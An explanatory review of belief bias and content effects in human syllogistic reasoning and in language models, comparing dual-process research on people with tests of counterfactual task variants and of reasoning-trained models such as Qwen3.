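# Reasoning-trained models on counterfactual and content-biased tasks

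## What are content effects, counterfactual variants and reasoning-trained models?

A content effect is a change in logical judgement caused by what a problem is about, while its logical form stays the same. People reliably show such effects. They accept a bad argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion, and they solve a logic puzzle about under-age drinking more often than the same puzzle about letters and numbers. Content effects also appear in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. These models also tend to make more mistakes when someone changes a familiar task, for instance by asking for a sum in base 9 instead of base 10.

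Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to work through problems in writing before answering. Dual-process theory, the view that human judgement combines fast intuition (System 1) with slow deliberation (System 2), suggests that such models should rely less on belief and habit. Testing this prediction requires a way to measure that reliance.

### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It can therefore be valid even if all its statements are false, or invalid even if they are all true. Plausibility is a property of a single statement, and experimenters usually classify a statement as either plausible or implausible. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the actual world and implausible if it is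 false.

Validity depends on form and plausibility on content, so an experimenter can vary them separately. The standard material is the syllogism, an argument with two premises, three terms and one conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote theirs in sets of four that share the same terms. One set is about flowers, reptiles and animals:

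| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No flowers are animals; all reptiles are animals; so no flowers are reptiles. | No flowers are animals; all reptiles are flowers; so no reptiles are animals. |
| Invalid | No flowers are reptiles; all reptiles are animals; so no flowers are animals. | No flowers are animals; all flowers are reptiles; so no reptiles are animals. |

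Both arguments in the top row are valid. If all reptiles were flowers and no flowers were animals, then no reptile could be an animal, even though that conclusion is false in reality. The bottom-left argument is easy to mistake for a valid one because its premises and conclusion are all true. Its conclusion doesn't follow, because an argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion (no cats are dogs, all dogs are mammals, so no cats are mammals). The bottom-right argument is invalid for the same reason (no dogs are cats, all dogs are mammals, so no mammals are cats).

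An item is congruent if its argument is valid and its conclusion plausible, or if its argument is invalid and its conclusion implausible. Items with the other two combinations are incongruent. A solver who ignores the premises and judges only whether the conclusion is true gets every congruent item right and every incongruent item wrong. Belief bias is the tendency to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones regardless of validity, which leads to errors on incongruent items.

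A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the top-right cell always requires the solver to suppose something untrue. The top-left cell doesn't always require this. A model that fails in the top-right cell may therefore be reacting to the false premise rather than the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues told both people and models to assume that the first two sentences were true, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

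Belief bias is only one content effect. Content also affects performance on the Wason selection task, which has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. In one version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, since a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule, but many people pick D and 3. Many more people get it right when the rule is "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or ..." and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

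### The content-effect score

Bertolazzi and colleagues put the size of the effect into one number, the content-effect score (CE). With A for accuracy on one cell of the table:

CE = ½ × [(A valid-plausible − A valid-implausible) + (A invalid-implausible − A invalid-plausible)]

The first difference measures how much a plausible conclusion raises accuracy on valid arguments, and the second measures how much an implausible conclusion raises it on invalid ones. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no average difference to accuracy, 1 means plausibility determines every answer, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

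To measure it, they built 1,280 syllogisms from ten triples of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and set aside 30% for testing. One of their models was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with no reasoning training. Answering straight away, it got 100.00% of the valid-plausible items right, 60.92% of the valid-implausible, 98.04% of the invalid-implausible and 67.50% of the invalid-plausible. So CE is (100.00 − 60.92 + 98.04 − 67.50) / 2 = 34.8 points, or 0.348.

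The same figure is perhaps easier to read as average accuracy on congruent items (99.0%) minus average accuracy on incongruent ones (64.2%). The overall accuracy of 81.6% doesn't show that almost all the mistakes were on incongruent items, where logic and belief disagree.

A low CE doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons well. A solver that calls every argument valid has a CE of 0, and random guessing gives a CE of 0 on average. Accuracy also limits CE. Because accuracy on congruent items can't exceed 100%, a model with average accuracy *a* (above one half) can have a CE of at most 2 × (1 − *a*), which is 0.10 at 95% accuracy. A tiny CE from a nearly perfect model therefore mainly shows that the model makes few mistakes. To learn whether belief still drives those mistakes, you have to look at which cells they fall in. Qwen2.5-32B had a CE close to its maximum of about 0.37.

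Some answer keys also depend on a convention. Bertolazzi and colleagues treat this argument as valid: all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines. The argument is valid in Aristotle's logic, which assumes that labradors exist. In modern logic, "all labradors are dogs" is true even if no labradors exist, so the argument needs the extra premise that they do. The convention applies to both plausible and implausible versions, so it should have little effect on CE, though it can lower a model's accuracy.

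### Counterfactual variants

A counterfactual variant is a version of a known task in which someone has changed a usual assumption or condition. The usual example is two-digit addition in different number bases, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used to test models. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9 it is 100, because each column carries at nine. Seven plus two is nine, which gives 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is also nine, which gives another 0 and carries 1 into the third column.

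Column addition works the same way in both bases, except that in base 9 you carry at 9 instead of 10. A solver who has learned the method should manage both, but one who has mostly memorised base-10 sums will do well in base 10 and badly in base 9, perhaps answering 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number. Recitation means giving the remembered answer or method for a familiar problem when the problem posed is different. The counterfactual drop is accuracy on the usual version of a task minus accuracy on its counterfactual variant.

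A drop in score may mean that the model never understood the changed rule, though. Wu and colleagues tested for this with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked what number comes after 78. The answer is 79 in base 10 and 80 in base 9. A model that answers 80 and then gets the sum wrong understands the rule but can't apply it throughout the addition.

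The other worry is that the variant may be harder than the original task. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. Wu and colleagues tried to match difficulty but admitted that an objective measure of it may not exist.

Base-9 addition is a changed-rule task, meaning that its unusual rule is stated openly. An altered puzzle is a well-known problem with a small, unannounced edit that changes the answer. In the old river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat with room for only one of them, never leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat is changed to hold all three, one crossing is enough, and a solver who still lists seven is reciting the solution to the original puzzle.

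Changed-rule tasks and altered puzzles test different things. In a changed-rule task, the solver is told to depart from habit, and the difficulty is doing so consistently. An altered puzzle comes with no such warning, so the solver must first notice the change. This is also why a comprehension check works poorly for altered puzzles, since a question about the edit would reveal it.

"Counterfactual" also has an older use, for questions about what would have happened, such as whether the barn would have burned down if the watchman had stayed awake. Such questions draw on causal knowledge of the world under its usual rules. Wu and colleagues distinguish these questions from their own tasks, and the questions are also a separate subject from content effects and recitation.

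### Chain of thought, prompted and trained

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A model that must answer immediately can use only the computation behind the first few tokens. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, lets it record partial results, such as "carry 1" in an addition problem, and use them later.

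The easiest way to get a chain of thought from a model is to ask for one. Wu and colleagues did this by adding "Let's think step by step" to their prompts. This kind of prompting changes the model's response but not the model itself.

Reasoning-trained models have been through an extra stage of training, usually reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, programming tasks and other questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out a chain of thought each time. The program marks the results, and training makes the kind of text found in successful attempts more likely and the kind found in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to spell out the correct way to reason. Over many rounds, the chains tend to grow longer, and models develop useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end. OpenAI's o1, released in September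 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind.

The reward typically depends on the final answer, so reciting a remembered answer lowers the reward only when that answer is wrong for the problem. It is unclear in advance whether mathematics and code contain enough such cases to change how a model handles a syllogism about reptiles.

Many of these models have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the chain of thought on or off, and some have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much of it the model uses. Turning thinking off removes the chain of thought but leaves the training in place, so experimenters can separate the effects of the two. Comparing a reasoning-trained model with an older model doesn't separate them, because the models differ in both and usually in size and training data too.

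### Lampinen and colleagues on models and people

The question comes from two studies, both of which tested models from before reasoning training. Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, posted the first version of their study in 2022, when they tested only language models. In 2023 they added human participants and reworked the tasks so that people and models got nearly the same wording. They wrote new problems throughout because psychologists' classic items are widely available online and could easily have been in the training data.

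The easiest of the three tasks was to complete a comparison such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…", or its reverse, with puddles bigger than seas. The second used twelve sets of syllogisms like the one about flowers and reptiles. The third was the Wason task, with twelve realistic rules (skydivers must have a parachute) and twelve arbitrary ones (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion). Each task also had a version with nonsense words such as "vuffs" and "feps".

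The main experiments covered five models: Chinchilla, the medium and large versions of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (the large version after further training to follow instructions) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to fixed answers, such as "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid", rather than having it write a response. On the syllogisms and the Wason task, they corrected for how probable each answer was without the question. They also had 625 people in the UK each answer one problem from each task online. Another 360 people took part later, with a 50 pence bonus for getting the Wason problem right.

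On the comparisons nearly everyone did well, and content made no detectable difference. On the syllogisms people and all five models were more accurate when content supported logic. The paper plots these accuracies and doesn't print them, but for three of the models its regression coefficients are enough to work them out:

| Model | Congruent items | Incongruent items | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.31 |
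| PaLM 2, medium | 85% | 27% | 0.58 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |

Guessing would give 50%. The medium PaLM 2 scored 27%, mostly judging whether the conclusion was true instead of whether it followed from the premises. Each row is based on only 96 judgements, so the exact figures are quite uncertain. Across the three tasks, larger models were generally more accurate but did not necessarily show weaker content effects, and training to follow instructions made no consistent difference.

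The Wason task was hard for both people and models. People did not score significantly above chance overall, and the large models generally scored higher than they did. Realistic rules helped people and all the models, though the advantage was only marginally significant for the medium PaLM 2 and Flan-PaLM 2. People tended to make the error of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often, so similar content effects don't necessarily come from similar processes.

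Scoring details affected the results more than one would like. Without the correction for answer probability, several models labelled every syllogism valid. Models that varied their answers were still biased towards believable conclusions, so the direction of the effect looks reliable, though its size looks much less certain.

Lampinen and colleagues offered two explanations for content effects in models. Models may copy the faulty inferences in the human writing they learn from. Or, because most text is believable, favoring believable sentences may help them predict it. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct. In both, the effect comes from learning to predict text, so later training with a different objective could weaken it.

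The journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), also includes an early hint that deliberation might reduce content effects. Chain-of-thought prompting moved a strong model from heavily content-biased answers on the Wason task to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Prompting helped only in some cases, and it helped most when the prompt included worked examples of exactly the reasoning required. The paper also reports similar content effects in several newer Gemini models on the syllogisms and the Wason task.

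### Wu and colleagues on default and counterfactual tasks

Wu and colleagues took eleven tasks that models were known to handle, changed a condition in each, and compared the two versions. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (both March 2023 versions), Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest PaLM 2. For most tasks, they ran each model with and without the step-by-step phrase. GPT-4 was the strongest. The table gives its results on five of the tasks with the phrase, and the last column gives the drop without it.

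| Task | What changed | Usual version | Variant | Drop (points) | Comprehension check | Drop without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 for base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 59.6 | 90.0% | 76.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 48.7 | 90.9% | 39.8 |
| Deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16.1 | 97.4% | 19.7 |
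| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 34.2 | 100% | 23.8 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 39.0 | 96.0% | 79.0 |

The comprehension checks make it hard to attribute these drops to a misunderstanding of the variants. GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops now stood, yet it judged openings barely better than chance. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably narrow the drop, at least for the models of 2023. It narrowed the drop on arithmetic, deduction and SET, but widened it on chess and predicting program output, because it helped more with the usual version than with the variant.

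The pattern across bases is the best evidence that recitation, and not just difficulty, explains the gap. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, yet GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and which appear far more often in text. With the step-by-step phrase, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, against 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. If longer sums were the cause, GPT-4 should have done at least as badly in base 8 as in base 9. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt helped a lot but did not close the gap. GPT-4 then scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10.

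The deduction task involves both recitation and content effects. Its variant keeps the logic of each problem but rewrites the premises so that they are false in the real world. In a separate analysis of the unaltered problems, Wu and colleagues found that models were right more often when the correct answer agreed with the model's own belief about whether the conclusion was true. This is another case of belief bias, in arguments longer than syllogisms.

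The measured drops could be larger than the true ones, because some variants may be harder for any solver, including people. They could also be smaller, because rotated drawings and base-9 sums certainly exist online, so a model may have memorised parts of the variants too. In the deduction task, a model could also in principle swap the odd words back to the familiar ones and solve the original. Wu and colleagues placed reasoning and reciting on a continuum, rather than concluding that the models only recite, because accuracy on the variants was mostly well above chance and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on its variant.

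## Does deliberate thinking reduce belief bias in people?

The expectation that reasoning-trained models should be less swayed by belief comes from research on people, which supports it only in part. People make fewer belief-driven errors when they have time and attention to spare, but the improvement is moderate. Many people who answer correctly also seem to have had the right answer from the start, rather than correcting a wrong one.

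### The 1983 experiments

Psychologists had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but often with badly worded problems or no statistical tests. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three better-controlled experiments on students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most of the students read passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, and judged whether a conclusion followed. One passage contained this argument: no cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the argument valid but leads to the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive.

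Every premise had the form "no A are B" or "some A are B", each of which means the same when reversed. This rules out an older explanation of belief bias, that people misread "all A are B" as "all B are A" and then reason correctly from the wrong premises.

The table gives the percentage of conclusions that people accepted as following, with a content-effect score (CE) worked out from those percentages.

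| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% | 0.50 |

In every experiment, people accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones, but belief influenced them at least as much as logic did. In the first experiment, they accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

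Belief also made more difference to invalid arguments than to valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity, so they accept conclusions that are merely possible given the premises. Evans and colleagues had some evidence against the first explanation from recordings of students thinking aloud. The students discussed the conclusion without mentioning any premise on 43% of believable problems and 38% of unbelievable ones, a difference too small to explain why belief mattered more for invalid arguments.

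### The dual-process account

Dual-process theory offers a general explanation of belief bias. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, fast, automatic Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower Type 2 reasoning intervenes. Type 2 reasoning supports hypothetical thinking and relies heavily on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The two types correspond to System 1 and System 2.

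A person's default System 1 response to the valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive is to reject it, because they recognise the conclusion as false. To accept it, they have to set that belief aside, suppose that the premises are true and work out whether the conclusion follows. If they don't start or finish this System 2 reasoning, they give the default answer.

On congruent items the default answer is already correct, so people don't need to deliberate to get it right. The theory therefore predicts that hampering deliberation will lower accuracy on incongruent items but not on congruent ones. It doesn't predict that deliberation always succeeds, since a person can think slowly and still get the logic wrong.

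### Limiting and encouraging deliberation

Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested the prediction in 2005 by making people judge syllogisms within ten seconds. The deadline substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct answers compared with the usual untimed procedure.

In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), the psychologist Wim De Neys limited attention instead of time. He gave eight syllogisms, half of them incongruent, to 308 first-year psychology students in Belgium. One group only judged the syllogisms. A second group had to remember three dots in a row while they reasoned, which takes little effort, and a third had to remember four scattered dots, which takes a lot. De Neys had measured each student's working-memory capacity beforehand.

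Remembering the dots made no detectable difference on congruent items. On incongruent items, remembering four dots rather than none lowered accuracy by 13% among students with high working-memory capacity, 16% in the middle group and 22% in the low group. This is good evidence that deliberation helps, because De Neys assigned the students to conditions at random. If the dots had merely made the syllogisms harder to read, accuracy on congruent items should have fallen too. The drop in the low-capacity group suggests that even these students normally deliberate, though less successfully.

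Telling people to be logical seems to do much less. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues instructed students to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated the instruction at the end. The students scored 0.50. The closest comparison is a group of 16 in the second experiment who also read passages and thought aloud but had the ordinary instructions, and their score works out at 0.50 too. Evans, Handley and Bacon found something similar with "if… then" arguments in *Reasoning under time pressure*. People drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, and telling them to assume the statements were true did not reduce the effect. People apparently understand the task but still can't stop their beliefs from affecting their answers.

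Differences between people generally fit the dual-process account. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) summarise earlier findings that belief sways people less if they have high cognitive ability and are disposed to think critically. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided people into three groups by how logical their answers were. The most biased group answered quickly, while the least biased took longer, especially on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

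A common measure of the disposition to deliberate is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra, in *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence* (2025), gave 104 people in Chile a three-question version of the test, along with syllogisms whose conclusions either condemned or excused sexual violence. The more people agreed with a conclusion, the more likely they were to call the argument valid. This effect was weaker in people with higher reflection scores, but only when the conclusions excused sexual violence, so a disposition to deliberate is at best an inconsistent protection against belief bias.

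In the comparison of people and models described in the previous section, Lampinen and colleagues found that people who took longer on the Wason card-selection task were more accurate. But this advantage appeared mainly with realistic rules, so the slower people had a larger content effect than the faster ones. None of these comparisons between people shows cause, since people who take longer may also differ in ability or motivation.

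### First answers that are already correct

If deliberation works by overriding a believable default answer, people who end up with the right answer on an incongruent item should usually start with the wrong one. The experiments above didn't check this, because they recorded only one answer per problem. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the problem again and let them take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

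They ran four experiments online with 419 people in total. In the first, they simply asked people to answer quickly. In the second, they set a limit of three seconds, which was roughly how long another group had needed just to read the last line and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer. The fourth combined the time limit with the dots, and people had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer as well. On average, the answers to the incongruent syllogisms came out like this:

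| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Correct | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.6% |

Of the trials that ended with a correct answer, 87.6% had started with one. People corrected a wrong first answer in 6% of trials and abandoned a right one in 3.6%. Combined with the matching figures for congruent items, these results give a CE of 0.314 for first answers and 0.295 for final ones, so the chance to reconsider hardly reduced belief bias.

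People's first answers were not all guesses. They were right 46% of the time on incongruent items, which is close to chance, but 77% of the time on congruent items. Bago and De Neys argue that people who were guessing would have done equally badly on both. A mixture of guessing and belief could also produce that difference, but its accuracy would average 50% across the two kinds of item, because belief lowers accuracy on incongruent items as much as it raises it on congruent ones. The actual average was 62%, so logic had some influence on first answers. People were also fairly consistent. In the first experiment, 44% showed the same pattern on all four incongruent syllogisms, compared with the one in eight expected if people had tossed a coin for each first answer and kept it. Some of the correct first answers were probably still lucky, so the 87.6% figure overstates how often people reason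 correctly at once.

Bago and De Neys conclude that people can intuit the logical answer as well as the believable one, and that they usually give the answer for which their intuition is stronger. Confidence ratings give this some support. Even people who were right both times were about five points less confident in their first answers than they were on congruent items, as if they had noticed a conflict. People who were wrong both times showed a similar tendency on the syllogisms, but it wasn't statistically significant. Earlier work by Handley and colleagues is consistent with this conclusion. People asked to judge only whether a conclusion was believable were slower and less accurate when its validity conflicted with its believability. Thompson (2018) likewise cites evidence that both belief-based and validity-based reasoning can be fast, and treats it as a challenge to explanations that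 rely on speed.

These findings don't refute the older account. As Bago and De Neys acknowledge, the most common pattern was still a wrong answer that went uncorrected, and people who changed their answers took longer and had been less confident to begin with. The study also provides little evidence about what sustained deliberation would achieve, because participants were given time to think but didn't have to use it.

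The results under memory load are harder to reconcile with De Neys's earlier study. People were right both times on 46% of incongruent syllogisms in the third experiment, when they had to remember a pattern of dots, and on 35% in the first, when they did not. Bago and De Neys discarded trials on which people misremembered the pattern, which may have removed the cases where the load interfered most. That explanation is a guess, and the evidence that load increases belief bias looks weaker than it did in 2006.

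### Thinking that defends the first answer

People can also use deliberation to justify an answer they have already chosen. Evans and colleagues looked for signs of this in what their students said. Across the three experiments, students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises 68% of the time. Those who rejected it mentioned both only 19% of the time, and 63% of them brought in irrelevant information, such as facts from elsewhere in the passage or from general knowledge.

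A second analysis included only the students who thought aloud while solving the problem, and examined the order in which they mentioned things. The table gives the percentage of incongruent problems on which they answered according to belief.

| What the student talked about | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | 70% | 73% |
| The conclusion, then the premises | 48% | 78% |
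| The premises, then the conclusion | 30% | 54% |

People showed the least belief bias when they started from the premises, though they still showed some. When they looked at the conclusion first and then the premises, they showed less bias on valid arguments but not on invalid ones. A believable conclusion is easy to defend if nothing in the premises contradicts it. To reject it, a person has to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

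These are correlations, and people may not have decided in the way they describe. Evans and colleagues think some of the comments record real reasoning and others are rationalisations of a decision. Either way, the amount of thinking may matter less than whether people start from the premises or from a verdict.

### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar for "valid"?

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged the idea that belief interferes with reasoning. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. Applied to reasoning, the theory assumes that each argument produces some feeling of validity, generally stronger for valid arguments, and that a person says "valid" when the feeling passes a threshold. Belief could make valid and invalid arguments harder to tell apart, or it could leave that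 ability unchanged and lower the threshold for believable conclusions.

A made-up example shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose the feeling of validity follows a bell curve, with the average for valid arguments one standard deviation above the average for invalid ones, whatever the conclusion. Put the threshold half a standard deviation above the invalid average for unbelievable conclusions, and half a standard deviation below it for believable ones. The person then accepts:

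| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 93% | 69% |
| Invalid | 69% | 31% |

This person tells valid arguments from invalid ones equally well in both columns. Yet belief changes the acceptance rate by 38 points on invalid arguments and 24 on valid ones, the same kind of pattern that Evans and colleagues found. So acceptance rates alone can't show that belief made anyone reason worse. Researchers also need data such as confidence ratings, which show how the person would answer with stricter and looser thresholds. Dube and colleagues found evidence only that belief shifts the threshold.

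Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, defends the older view using a test in which people pick the valid argument from a pair instead of judging arguments one at a time. When the two conclusions are equally believable, a general willingness to say "valid" doesn't help people choose. Four such experiments still produced evidence that people reason better about conclusions they find unbelievable.

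Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, then found conditions under which each side is right. Using the same kind of analysis as Dube and colleagues, they found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect on accuracy also disappeared under time pressure and among people of lower cognitive ability. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation simply removes belief bias. People may set a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions without any thought, while reasoning more carefully about unbelievable ones takes time and ability. Deliberation could therefore weaken the first source of belief bias and create the second.

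CE can fall because a person gets better at logic, even if belief shifts their threshold as much as before. In the example above, CE is 0.31. If the person's logic improved so much that valid arguments averaged three standard deviations above invalid ones, CE would fall to 0.19 with both thresholds unchanged.

### System 1 and System 2 in language models

Researchers have applied the terms System 1 and System 2 to language models in incompatible ways. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) treats a model with reasoning switched off as similar to System 1 and the same model at high reasoning effort as similar to System 2. It cites several others who describe step-by-step reasoning as a counterpart of System 2. The comparison is appealing partly because earlier models made the same mistakes as people. For example, GPT-3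 often gave 10 cents as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

Halimeh and colleagues had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store, for a total of 3,600 runs. High reasoning effort made the models less likely to keep preselected options, but more likely to follow information about what other people chose. This is a reason not to assume that more reasoning reduces every bias, although the study did not test belief bias. The authors limit their comparison with people to behavior and do not claim that models contain two cognitive systems.

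*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write their output one token at a time. It reserves "System 1" for fast systems that turn an input directly into a decision, such as whether an email is spam. Under this definition, a chatbot that answers "valid" without any chain of thought belongs to System 2, whereas for Halimeh and colleagues it resembles System 1. Halimeh and colleagues' usage is the one that can be used to predict belief bias, because it compares the same model with and without deliberation.

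### Four predictions for models

If a chain of thought does for a model what deliberation is supposed to do for a person, four things should follow.

1. Belief bias should shrink when a model thinks. With thinking mode on, the same model should have a lower CE than with it off, mostly because it gets more incongruent items right. A model that is already near its ceiling without thinking can't provide much of a test.

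2. More thinking should shrink it further. CE should fall as reasoning effort rises, at least until accuracy levels off. The two-response experiments give a reason for doubt, since most people who got the right answer had it at the start.

3. Belief bias should survive where thinking is cut short. A limit on the length of the chain of thought is the nearest equivalent of a deadline. It should hurt incongruent items more than congruent ones, because a general loss of accuracy on both would only show that the task had become harder.

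4. Belief bias may persist when thinking defends a first guess. The chain of thought would then settle on the believable answer early and spend the rest of its length supporting it. Extra length wouldn't help in such cases, and it might make a wrong answer look better supported.

The last prediction partly conflicts with the second, so a finding that longer thinking leaves belief bias unchanged wouldn't by itself refute the dual-process view, though it would count against the simple version in which deliberation reliably corrects intuition. To tell whether a model is rationalizing an initial guess, researchers would have to examine the order of its reasoning, much as Evans and colleagues did with their students, or find out what it would have answered before reasoning.

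The analogy between human and model reasoning is weakest on the central claim of Evans and Stanovich's theory, that people use two different kinds of process, one of which depends on working memory. In a model, the same network produces both the immediate answer and the chain of thought, token by token. Whatever biases the immediate answer toward a believable conclusion can therefore also influence every step of the written reasoning. However, the premises and intermediate steps remain in the text, so a long argument doesn't strain the model's memory the way remembering four dots strains a student's.

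Reinforcement learning can change the answers a model gives even with thinking switched off. These experiments have no equivalent, because a deadline changes only how long a person can think.

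## Do reasoning-trained models still judge syllogisms by how believable they are?

In the tests published so far, most reasoning-trained models that finish their thinking judge syllogisms almost equally well whether or not the conclusion is believable. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, still has a small belief bias after thinking. A few tests report much larger biases, but these are probably due more to unfinished answers and a tendency towards one verdict than to belief.

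### Ten models with and without a chain of thought

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten open models on the 384 syllogisms they had held back. They prompted each model once to reply only "valid" or "invalid" and once to reason step by step first. Four are reasoning-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The other six are ordinary chat models from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family and Google's Gemma 3 family. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

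| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, chain of thought | CE, direct answer | CE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% | 89.7% | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.5% | 94.8% | 0.361 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 94.6% | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.0% | 89.3% | 0.213 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 94.7% | 0.129 | −0.006 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3% | 97.5% | 0.182 | 0.021 |
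| Qwen3-4B | 80.6% | 97.9% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.218 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 98.5% | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.9% | 95.6% | 0.063 | 0.064 |

CE fell in nine of the ten models, and the overall difference between the two prompts is too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy improved mostly on incongruent items, as dual-process theory predicts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 97.7% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but only from 97.3% to 98.7% on those with plausible conclusions.

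Reasoning training isn't necessary to reduce this bias. The two larger Gemma models also ended up with a CE close to zero, and prompting alone removed most of the bias in Qwen2.5. When thinking, the Qwen3 models had the lowest average CE (0.025, against 0.040 for Gemma 3 and 0.105 for Qwen2.5), even though they were prompted to keep their thinking concise to save computing time.

Models don't always reason step by step when prompted to. Bertolazzi and colleagues repeated the test with two other wordings of each prompt. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered at once under both new wordings of the step-by-step prompt, and Qwen3-4B answered at once under one of them. Averaged over the three wordings, Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate with the "chain of thought" prompt than without it.

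### The bias that remains in Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B's CE stayed the same, but its errors changed a good deal. The percentages for the four cells work out to these counts:

| | Items | Errors, direct answer | Errors, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 75 | 3 | 1 |
| Valid, implausible | 87 | 9 | 11 |
| Invalid, plausible | 120 | 17 | 3 |
| Invalid, implausible | 102 | 8 | 1 |

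Thinking removed 21 of the 37 errors, all 21 on invalid arguments. The model made 12 errors on valid arguments with or without thinking, and with thinking 11 of the 12 were on implausible conclusions. So the two halves of the CE moved in opposite directions, with the effect of plausibility falling from 6.3 points to 1.5 on invalid arguments and rising from 6.3 to 11.3 on valid ones.

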